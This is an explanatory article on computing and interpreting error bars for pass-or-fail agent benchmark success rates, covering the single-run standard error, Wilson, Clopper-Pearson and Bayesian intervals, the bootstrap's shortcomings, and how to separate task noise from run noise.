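# Error bars for agent benchmarks scored pass or fail: the standard error of a success rate and what it leaves out

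## What a success rate on an agent benchmark is an estimate of

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with an automatic check on each result. Most of these benchmarks reduce an agent's work on a task to a single pass or fail, as Hu notes in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026), and the published score is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent solved. Developers quote success rates when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. OpenAI has used a success rate to track how autonomously its models could act, as part of its framework for catastrophic risks.

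The right size for a success rate's error bar depends on what the rate is meant to estimate, and there are at least three possibilities.

### One attempt, one run, one score

SWE-bench Verified is the most widely used benchmark for coding agents, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). Its tasks come from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, each with the fix that the project's developers accepted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers then screened 1,699 of these tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that passed.

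One of the 500 tasks involves SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The agent has to repair the library.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a typical attempt in the research group's runs of the benchmark. The agent starts from a prompt that contains the bug report, a list of tools, a budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and an instruction not to modify the tests. The model takes one action, such as a shell command that searches the code for `kernS`. The harness (some authors say scaffold), the program that supplies the model's tools, context and limits, runs the command and returns the output. The model then uses that output to choose its next action. On this task an agent would probably reproduce the crash, find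 the faulty line, edit the file and try the expression again. The attempt runs in a container without network access. Epoch AI has deleted the project's later history from the container because it includes the human fix. The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or exceeds its token limits.

The grader then runs tests that the agent never saw. One calls `kernS` on the offending expression and compares the result with the right answer. Others check that the edit has not broken the rest of the library; the original SWE-bench has a median of 51 such tests per task. The attempt passes only if every test passes, so an almost correct repair scores the same as no repair.

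A run is one pass over the whole benchmark, with one attempt per task. If 200 of 500 attempts pass, the score is 40%. The number of tasks, n, can differ between evaluators. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477. The score also depends on the harness as well as the model. OpenAI pointed out that on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original, GPT-4 had scored 2.7% with one early harness and 28.3% with another. According to the SWE-bench leaderboard page, even results from versions 1 and 2 of the benchmark's own standard harness are not necessarily comparable.

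Some results change when the same agent is run again. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a task from the web framework Django that one model failed on one attempt and passed on another with identical settings. Each task i therefore has a task success probability, p_i, which is the chance that a given agent passes it on a fresh attempt. An easy task may have a p_i of 1, while a badly built one may have a p_i close to 0 however good the agent is. For example, OpenAI found a task in the original SWE-bench that an agent could pass only by reproducing the exact wording of a warning message missing from the bug report.

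A single attempt at a task gives only a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show p_i directly. The share of K attempts at the same task that pass is an estimate of p_i, and a rough one when K is small. The success rate is this share averaged over the n tasks. When K = 1, it is the ordinary score from one run. Bjarnason and colleagues used n = 500 and K = 10 for each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

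### Standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval

Suppose someone runs an agent five times on the same 500 tasks and gets 38%, 39%, 40%, 41% and 42%, for an average of 40%. Going from 40% to 42% is a rise of two percentage points, or 5% in relative terms. Differences between scores, and error bars on them, are normally given in percentage points.

The standard deviation measures how far single scores typically lie from their average. The distances here are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of scores, gives 2.5. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.6 points. This is realistic, since Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points across their twelve combinations.

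The standard error measures how far the average would typically land from the true value if someone repeated the whole exercise. It equals the standard deviation of the single scores divided by the square root of the number of independent scores, which here is 1.6/√5, or 0.7 points. More runs would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same, because they don't make any single run less variable.

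A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If many people repeated the exercise and each computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With plenty of data, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. With only five scores, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the usual correction raises the multiplier to 2.78, which gives an interval from 38% to 42%.

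All five runs used the same 500 tasks, so the interval is only for the success rate on those tasks, which may not be the rate a reader wants to know.

### Three questions

A team that has changed its harness and wants to check whether the change broke anything needs to know how the agent would do, on average, if it repeated these same tasks. That is the average of its success probabilities on the n tasks, p_1 to p_n. The only uncertainty comes from run noise (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls it prediction noise), which is the variation in the score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. With enough runs under unchanged conditions, the error bar shrinks to almost nothing.

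**How would the agent do on new tasks of the same kind?** Most readers of a leaderboard care about this, rather than how well the agent fixes 500 bugs that human developers fixed years ago. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* takes the same view of most evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the idea precise by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. Another draw could have contained easier or harder ones, so the error bar must also cover task noise, the uncertainty from having these tasks and not others of the same kind. Running the agent more times on the same tasks doesn't reduce task noise. The single-run standard error for this question is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one run's success rate and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 40% on 500 tasks it is 2.2 points, which gives an interval from about 36% to 44%.

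The US standards institute NIST made the same distinction in February 2026. Its *New Report* separates "benchmark accuracy", on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", across the wider universe of similar questions, and illustrates the difference with language models' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, so some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Two analysts can therefore disagree about whether the same results show that one model is better, and both be right, because they are estimating different accuracies.

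The standard error formula assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a larger population, but benchmark builders seldom choose them that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least part of their task set. SWE-bench Verified was sampled partly at random. Its builders removed every task that any one of three annotators had flagged as seriously flawed, kept as many of the longest remaining tasks as they could, and filled the rest of the 500 places at random. The population it represents is something like "well-described problems in popular Python libraries whose developers write tests". A standard error can account for the chance variation in drawing tasks from that population, but not for how the agent's success rate would differ on other work, such as a bank's old Java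 code.

If a user gives an agent a single bug to fix, a benchmark success rate of 40% is a fair forecast of whether it will succeed, provided the bug resembles the benchmark's tasks and the user knows nothing more. The attempt will either pass or fail, so an interval around 40% doesn't describe its outcome. More runs and more tasks would make the 40% estimate more precise, but the outcome of that one attempt would remain as uncertain as before.

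The user would find it more useful to know the success probability for that particular task, or at least how much the p_i vary across tasks. Suppose two agents both average 40% on 500 tasks. One always passes the same 200 tasks and always fails the other 300, while the other has p_i = 0.4 on every task. As Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the mean success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. Users can learn which tasks the predictable agent is good at and use it only for those. The other agent has a 60% chance of failing any task, but a second try might succeed, which helps if the user can recognise a correct result.

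Rabanser and colleagues measure this with the average of (2p_i − 1)² over tasks, where p_i is estimated by the task's observed success rate. The measure is 1 if each task either always passes or always fails, and 0 if every task has a 50% chance of passing. The predictable agent above gets 1 and the erratic one 0.04. Real agents fall in between, and not always near 1. *Key Findings*, from the same Princeton group's reliability leaderboard, reports that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. It found a substantial gap in every model between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). That gap can't be estimated from a single run, which has only one attempt per task.

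### How scores are usually published

Success rates are usually reported as bare percentages. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their review, by 29 specialists, covers language-model benchmarks of every type, in papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. It leaves out what companies publish on their own websites, where many agent scores first appear. The 16% is therefore best read as a figure for academic benchmarks a couple of years ago. Nobody seems to have made a count of the same size for agent benchmarks alone.

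Smaller pieces of evidence on agents support the same conclusion. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark paper on agents that curate knowledge about fruit-fly genes, lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld as influential benchmarks that report scores without formal confidence intervals or significance tests. It names BrowserGym, a collection of web-browsing benchmarks, as an exception. Bjarnason and colleagues describe one run per task as standard practice in papers, model releases and leaderboards, and add that authors rarely state how many runs a score is based on. When OpenAI launched SWE-bench Verified, it disclosed in a footnote that its own scores came from a single run of each harness.

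Benchmark papers also leave out other details of how they ran their evaluations, and a standard error is of little use to a reader who cannot tell what was run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports had used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell which score to cite. They then rated how fully benchmark papers describe their evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Papers on eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and papers on four older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. The audit was a pilot with one auditor and twelve papers, and it did not rate error bars specifically.

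Papers that omit error bars commonly give cost as the reason. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on making agent benchmarks broader and harder, answers "No" to the conference checklist's question about error bars and explains that the cost of model access ruled out additional runs. That is a fair reason for not measuring run noise, but it doesn't justify omitting the single-run standard error, which requires only the score and the number of tasks. Miller recommends printing the number of tasks and the standard error next to every score, with the standard error in parentheses, as other sciences do.

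According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), a few percentage points often separate the top places on coding leaderboards, yet readers treat the scores as precise measurements. Hu re-scored published results and found that adjacent scores in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests.

A paper that reports an interval should state which source of variation it covers, but few do. *FlyAOC* does this well. It scores the share of known facts that an agent recovers rather than pass or fail, but the same problem applies. Its intervals come from resampling the genes that serve as its tasks, and the paper warns readers not to mistake them for the variation they would see if they ran the agents again.

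## The standard error of a single run, derived and interpreted

The single-run standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), follows from the variance of one pass-or-fail outcome and the fact that the variances of independent outcomes add. As before, p is the success rate in one run on n tasks. It estimates μ, the agent's success rate across the whole population of similar tasks, which nobody can observe directly.

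### From one outcome to a whole run

Suppose an evaluator draws one task at random from the population and lets the agent attempt it once, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. The agent passes with probability μ, so the average outcome is μ.

The variance of an outcome, which is the square of its standard deviation, is its average squared distance from that average. A pass lies 1 − μ above the average and happens with probability μ. A fail lies μ below it and happens with probability 1 − μ. The variance is therefore

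μ(1 − μ)² + (1 − μ)μ² = μ(1 − μ).

With μ = 0.4, the variance μ(1 − μ) is 0.24. This is true whether the agent always passes 40% of the tasks and always fails the rest, or has a 40% chance of passing each task. The formula therefore includes run noise but doesn't show how much of the variance comes from it.

The number of passes in a run is the sum of n such outcomes. Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of passes has variance nμ(1 − μ). For 500 tasks and μ = 0.4, the variance is 120 and the standard deviation is about 11, so the agent would typically pass 200 tasks, give or take 11. If tasks tend to pass or fail together, the outcomes are not independent and the true variance is larger than nμ(1 − μ).

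The success rate is the number of passes divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its standard deviation by n and its variance by n², so the variance of the success rate is μ(1 − μ)/n. Its square root is the standard error, √(μ(1 − μ)/n). In the example, dividing the standard deviation of 11 passes by 500 gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points.

Since μ is unknown, the last step substitutes the observed rate p for it. In the middle of the range, this barely changes the standard error. If an agent scored 40% when its true rate was 45%, the standard error would be 2.19 points instead of 2.22. Close to 0% or 100%, the substitution makes the standard error unreliable.

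Miller also gives a formula for scores of any kind, which divides the standard deviation of the task scores by √n. Benchmarks that award partial credit need this version. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when all of them are either 0 or 1, so the pass-or-fail formula makes the error bars on partial-credit scores too wide. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on the Llama 3 models.

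### Four times the tasks for half the error

| Tasks (n) | Standard error at p = 50% | 95% interval at p = 50% | Standard error at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 28% to 72% | 6.7 points |
| 89 | 5.3 points | 40% to 60% | 3.2 points |
| 165 | 3.9 points | 42% to 58% | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% | 0.9 points |

The standard error is largest at a success rate of 50% and changes slowly around it. At 30% or 70% it is only 8% smaller, so 50 percentage points divided by √n is a good quick estimate for any score in that range.

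Going from 500 tasks to 2,000 halves the standard error because lucky and unlucky outcomes have more chances to cancel. At a 50% success rate, the typical error in the number of passes grows from about 11 to about 22, but the 22 is out of 2,000, so the error in the success rate falls from 2.2 points to 1.1. Reducing it to half a point would take 10,000 tasks.

Few benchmark builders can afford to quadruple the number of tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual 95% interval), cite CUAD, a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of about $2 million. At the same cost per contract, halving the standard error would bring the total to about $8 million. They argue that benchmarks are getting smaller, because realistic and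 specialised tasks cost more to write. MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, has 75 tasks, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 5.8 points. Large benchmarks also shrink when someone reports results for parts of them. SWE-bench Verified sorts its 500 tasks into four levels of difficulty, and only the tasks in a level count towards the sample size for that level's error bar.

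### Are benchmark tasks a random draw?

The derivation relies on Miller's assumption that the tasks are drawn at random from a larger population. One objection is that most benchmarks' tasks were not drawn this way, and there is no list of all possible bug reports to sample from. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) makes the related point that because benchmarks test a fixed set of tasks, it is difficult to reason about how a model would do on others. The paper contrasts this with testing on held-out data drawn at random from a known distribution.

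A reader who accepts the objection and gives up on the larger population can still ask how well the agent does on these particular tasks. If the outcomes are independent of one another, the single-run standard error is too large for that question, because it includes variation from drawing different tasks when the tasks are fixed. In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the interval from the simple average was much wider than necessary for accuracy on the fixed set.

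Most readers do care about tasks outside the benchmark, though. If the same builders had followed the same procedure but started from other bug reports, they would have built a different benchmark, and the agent would have got a somewhat different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* describes the alternative as "another equally good N questions". The same paper gives two cases where this idea doesn't apply. One is a driving-theory test whose questions are all public, and the other is an attempt on a specific open problem such as P versus NP, where nobody cares how they would have done on a similar problem.

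I think that reply is good enough to justify the formula, but it doesn't define the population precisely, and the way builders choose tasks can make the true error larger or smaller than the formula gives. If they fix in advance how many tasks come from each category, the score would vary less from one such benchmark to another than the formula implies. If they take many tasks from the same few projects, it would probably vary more. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report behind NIST's announcement, argue that evaluators should choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. For a success rate, even one sentence about which tasks the benchmark is meant to represent would help a lot.

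### What the 95% refers to

The multiplier 1.96 in the usual interval comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A single outcome is not normally distributed, since it can only be 0 or 1. But the central limit theorem states that the average of many independent outcomes is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the single outcomes, as long as their variance is finite.

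The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains μ over many repetitions. A team with only one interval, say 36% to 44%, can't tell whether that interval is among the 5% that miss μ. Strictly speaking, the 95% isn't the probability that μ lies between 36% and 44%.

If a second team tests the agent on 500 fresh tasks, its score will fall inside the first team's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. The second score has an error of its own, so the typical gap between the two scores is √2 times the single-run standard error. A reader who sees a replication fall just outside a published interval therefore shouldn't conclude that something went wrong.

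### Twenty passes out of twenty

Suppose an agent passes all 20 tasks of a benchmark. Then p = 1, the standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, and the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 12% chance of passing all 20 tasks, and one with a true rate of 95% has a 36% chance.

With 19 passes out of 20 tasks, the interval runs from 85% to 105%, which includes impossible values. The same problem occurs with 1 to 3 passes or 17 to 19 passes out of 20. With 500 tasks, it occurs only when the agent passes or fails fewer than four of them.

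Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results. On a LangChain benchmark of 20 questions, in which an agent must spell out strings using 26 tools that each type one letter, some models' 95% intervals had zero width and others extended past 0% or 100%. Both faults also appeared on a set of 15 competition mathematics problems.

The trouble comes from using the observed rate to compute the standard error. Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this by giving every candidate value of μ its own standard error. It keeps a candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

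|p − μ| ≤ z√(μ(1 − μ)/n), with z = 1.96.

Take the agent with 20 passes. If its true rate were 90%, the standard error would be 6.7 points. The observed 100% is 10 points away, or 1.5 standard errors, so 90% stays in the interval. If the true rate were 80%, the standard error would be 8.9 points and the observed score would be 2.2 standard errors away, so 80% is out. Squaring both sides of the condition gives a quadratic equation in μ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

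[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For 20 passes out of 20, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²) = 20/23.84, or about 84%, and the upper end is 100%. The centre of the interval is the success rate the agent would have if it had attempted about four more tasks and passed half of them. Those extra tasks can shift the centre substantially in a run of 20 tasks, but they have almost no effect in a run of 500.

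The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. It excludes a value of μ if, at that value, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one is below 2.5%, or the probability of a result at least as low is below 2.5%. An agent with true rate μ passes all 20 tasks with probability μ²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives μ = 0.83, so the interval for an agent that passes all 20 runs from about 83% to 100%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage, meaning that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate, but the intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

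A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about μ before seeing the results. If the prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after s passes and f fails the updated distribution, the posterior, is

Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).

The Beta distributions are a standard family of curves on 0 to 1, and most statistics software includes them. Cutting off 2.5% of the area under the posterior curve at each end leaves a 95% credible interval. For 20 passes and no fails, the posterior is Beta(21, 1) and the interval runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. It excludes 100% only because the method always cuts 2.5% off the upper end. With a credible interval, you can say that μ lies inside it with 95% probability, which is what people usually want to say, but only if you accept the prior.

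| Result | Simple formula | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 75% to 100% | 76% to 99% |
| 10 of 20 | 28% to 72% | 30% to 70% | 27% to 73% | 30% to 70% |
| 200 of 500 | 36% to 44% | 36% to 44% | 36% to 44% | 36% to 44% |

All four methods need only the number of passes and the number of tasks. A developer who publishes those two numbers lets readers compute whichever interval they prefer.

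### How often the intervals miss

An interval of zero width is obviously wrong, but it is harder to tell whether an ordinary-looking interval is too narrow, because the true success rate is unknown. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated benchmark results from 100 known success rates, drawn evenly from the range 0 to 1. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), for a total of 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They then computed intervals by each method and counted how many contained the true rate.

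With 100 tasks, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer tasks. Wilson and Beta intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, even for the smallest benchmarks.

The 92.5% is an average over agents of all abilities, and the shortfall depends heavily on the true rate. With 100 tasks, the exact coverage is 94.3% for an agent with a true rate of 50% but only 87.7% for one with a true rate of 95%. The second agent has a 12% chance of passing 98 tasks or more. At 98 passes, the formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval that starts at 95.3%, just above the true rate. A lucky score both raises the interval and narrows it. With 500 tasks and a true rate of 95%, coverage is still only about 93%. Benchmarks that agents have nearly solved therefore need a better interval than the simple one, even when they have hundreds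 of tasks.

The simulation favored the Beta interval because its prior matched the distribution from which the true rates were drawn. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the rates from narrower ranges and by fixing them at 50%, 80% and 95%. With a mismatched prior, the Beta intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of tasks grew.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reached much the same conclusion with different data. Arawjo simulated results at twelve pass rates from 2% to 98%, and also took small random samples from large sets of real benchmark results to check whether the intervals contained the score on the full set. For pass-or-fail results, the best methods were Wilson's and the Jeffreys interval, a Beta interval with a slightly different prior. The real data came mostly from question-answering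 benchmarks rather than agent benchmarks, but this shouldn't matter much for a single success rate, since the calculation uses only the counts. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks.

Miller recommends the simple formula, on the grounds that the central limit theorem applies to any benchmark with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their title, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, suggests. They accept that the simple formula is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, and they deliberately don't name a number of tasks above which it is safe. They argue that Wilson and Beta intervals are just as easy to compute, do no worse on large benchmarks and do much better on small ones.

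I find that convincing for intervals. The standard error is still worth publishing because it is easy to combine with others. As Miller points out, a reader can use the standard errors of two separately published scores to test the difference between them. The choice of interval method moves the ends by about a tenth of a percentage point for 200 passes out of 500, but it moves the lower end by nine points for 19 out of 20.

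### Why resampling the tasks doesn't help

The bootstrap is a popular alternative to these formulas. The analyst draws n results at random from the n observed results, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then computes the success rate of this sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the rates as the interval. Because the bootstrap doesn't assume a bell curve, it seems well suited to small benchmarks.

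For pass-or-fail results, the bootstrap mostly gives the same answer as the simple formula, with more computation. Each draw is a pass with probability p, the observed rate, so the artificial success rates have a standard deviation of exactly √(p(1 − p)/n). If the agent passed all 20 tasks, every artificial run also has 20 passes, and the interval again runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 passes, the bootstrap interval is 85% to 100%. It stays within the possible range, but its lower end is as far from Wilson's 76% as the simple formula's. Resampling can't add the agent's failures on tasks outside the sample, because they aren't in the data.

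Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely, even with 10,000 resamples per interval. Arawjo found them overconfident nearly everywhere and strongly advises against using them for fewer than 100 tasks. The bootstrap works on large benchmarks, but Miller considers it unnecessary there unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

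## What the single-run standard error mixes together

The formula for the single-run standard error contains only the sum of two variances, one from differences between tasks and one from the agent's inconsistency on each task.

### Splitting the variance

Drawing a task and attempting it are separate random events, though the derivation above combined them into one. The draw fixes the task's success probability p_i, and the agent then passes with that probability. The average of p_i over all tasks in the population is μ.

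On a given task, the variance of the outcome is p_i(1 − p_i), for the same reason that the overall variance was μ(1 − μ). Averaged over tasks, this is

mean of p_i(1 − p_i) = μ − mean of p_i².

The success probabilities also differ from task to task, with variance

Var(p_i) = mean of p_i² − μ².

When the two lines are added, the mean of p_i² cancels and μ − μ² remains. Therefore

μ(1 − μ) = Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i).

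The first term is the task variance and the second is the run variance. This split is a case of the law of total variance, which Miller applies in the same way to scores of any kind.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an example in which three quarters of the tasks in a population have a success probability of 0.2 and the rest have 0.8, so μ is 0.35. The task variance is 0.0675 and the run variance is 0.16, which add up to 0.2275, or 0.35 × 0.65. About 70% of the variance comes from the agent's inconsistency, even though the tasks differ a lot in difficulty.

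Dividing each variance by n and taking the square root turns it into an error in the score, called task noise for the task variance and run noise for the run variance. The squares of these two errors add up to the square of the single-run standard error, so task noise of 3 points and run noise of 4 points give a standard error of 5 points.

### Three agents that score 50%

The table shows three agents that each have a success rate of 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks.

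| Agent | Task variance | Run variance | Task noise | Run noise | Single-run standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same 50 tasks | 1/4 | 0 | 5.0 points | 0 | 5.0 points |
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Has success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |

The first agent would score exactly 50% every time it repeated the benchmark. Its 5-point standard error comes entirely from which tasks were drawn, since another 100 tasks might include 45 or 55 that it can solve. The second agent's score would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, whether the tasks were the same or new.

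The third agent is Miller's example. Its success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their mean is 1/2 and their mean square is 1/3. The task variance is therefore 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and the run variance is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Repeated attempts on the same tasks could remove at most the run variance, which is two thirds of the total.

### What the error bar from one run covers

The single-run standard error includes both the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and the randomness in a model's output, though it is often said to leave out the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* comes close to this claim when it says that methods such as the standard error "focus on the data noise", its term for task noise. But that remark accompanies an example in which the models answer deterministically, so there is no run noise to include. The paper's table of formulas gives p(1 − p)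 as the total variance, with both parts in it.

The single-run standard error already includes luck, because luck affects every attempt. This is easy to miss when each task is attempted only once, since there are no repeats to compare. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks, all the variation in its score comes from luck, and the formula gives the correct standard error of 5 points.

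If attempts are independent, the single-run standard error is also an upper limit on the run noise, because the task variance can't be negative. An agent that scores 40% on 500 tasks has run noise of at most 2.2 points. Two such runs would typically differ by at most 3.1 points, and would differ by more than about 6 points less than 5% of the time. A team that gets scores ten points apart from the same agent on the same tasks should suspect a problem that affected many tasks in one of the runs, such as a slow server.

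Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than they would if attempts were independent, especially with agents. A statistical model that allows for extra variation fitted their results much better on both AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The better fit doesn't identify the cause of the extra variation, but it is a reason to treat the upper limit as depending on the attempts being independent.

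A single run can't show how close the run noise is to its limit. When tasks are drawn at random, all three agents in the table produce 100 independent outcomes, each with a 50% chance of a pass. Their results have the same distribution, so no analysis of one run's passes and fails alone can tell the agents apart.

This matters most to a team that cares only about these particular tasks. That team needs the run noise alone, which is zero for the first agent and 5 points for the second. With one run, the team can use 5 points as a worst case, but it might then be treating a perfectly repeatable score as noisy.

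### Separating the parts with repeated attempts

A second attempt at every task is enough to estimate the run variance. Two attempts at task i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so the run variance is half the expected share of tasks on which they disagree. Suppose an agent averages 40% over two runs of 500 tasks and gets different results on 80 of them, or 16%. The run variance is then 0.08. The total variance is 0.24, so the task variance is about 0.16. A single run has run noise of 1.3 points, within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and task noise of 1.8 points.

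With K attempts per task, let p̂_i be the share of attempts at task i that pass. The obvious estimate of p_i(1 − p_i) is p̂_i(1 − p̂_i), but it is too low on average. The observed share varies around p_i with variance p_i(1 − p_i)/K, so the average of p̂_i² is larger than p_i² by that amount. It follows that

average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) = (1 − 1/K) × p_i(1 − p_i).

Multiplying by K/(K − 1) removes the bias. The two estimates are

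run variance ≈ K/(K − 1) × mean of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i)

task variance ≈ variance of p̂_i across tasks − (run variance)/K.

The subtraction in the second line is necessary because tasks with identical success probabilities would still have different pass shares after a few attempts. When the true task variance is small, the estimate can be slightly negative by chance, and the analyst should then treat it as zero.

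The correction doubles the estimated run variance when K = 2 and raises it by 11% when K = 10. It is still needed with more tasks, because the bias has the same direction on every task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives an example with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without the correction, estimates of the task variance in the difference between two models had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. This was a hard case because the task variance was much smaller than the run variance.

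A team could instead compute the standard deviation of the K run scores, which needs no task-level data but is far less precise than the task-level estimate when there are few runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of success, and estimated the variance of a run's score both ways. The estimate from the run scores had about 500 times the variance of the task-level estimate, so its typical error was about 22 times as large. However, the run scores also reflect anything that shifts many tasks in a run together, while the task-level estimate assumes no such shift occurred. If the run scores vary clearly more than the task-level estimate implies, the attempts probably weren't independent.

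Real agents differ widely in run noise. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed benchmark for computer-using agents, reports five runs on 50 tasks with the model Astra at low effort, with only the task seed changing between runs. The agent got full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on each of two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Its success rate was 87.2%, so the single-run standard error is 4.7 points, but the estimated run noise is only 1.3 points. This agent is close to the first one in the table. But the estimate depends on just two unstable tasks. With a faster input and output setting, five tasks were unstable and the estimated run noise was 2.0 points.

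*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found much less stability in five runs of GLM-5.1. Of 32 combinations of a scenario and a user persona, 15 passed every time, one never passed and 16 gave mixed results. Whatever the pass counts among those 16, these results imply run noise between 5.6 and 6.8 points and run variance of at least two fifths of the total. The benchmark's builders chose a mid-range model because they expected it to be unstable, so these figures aren't typical of agents.

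Tasks that an agent always passes or always fails add nothing to run noise. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) ran an unchanged agent with a small model eight times on 128 coding tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so the other 35 accounted for all the observed variation between runs. Run noise depends on how many of a benchmark's tasks are near the limit of the agent's ability, so an estimate of it from one model may be badly wrong for a stronger or weaker one.

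### Why a lower temperature may not help

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce run noise and get smaller error bars, because this may only turn run noise into task noise. The temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely next one. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely token.

Miller's argument uses true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The task variance is then 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, as before. At temperature 0, the model is always right on questions where that probability was above one half and always wrong on the others. The run variance falls to zero and the task variance rises to 1/4. The total stays at 1/4, so the single-run standard error does not change.

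Lowering the temperature to 0 removes one way to reduce the standard error. At temperature 1, repeated attempts on 100 questions could have brought it down from 5 points towards 2.9, but at temperature 0 every repeat gives the same answers.

Lowering the temperature to 0 can also change the score itself. In Miller's second example, the probabilities run evenly from 1/3 to 1, so the average score at temperature 1 is 67%. At temperature 0 the score rises to 75%, because three quarters of the questions have a probability above one half. The task variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. An evaluator who reported 75% would be describing a different system from the one people use at temperature 1.

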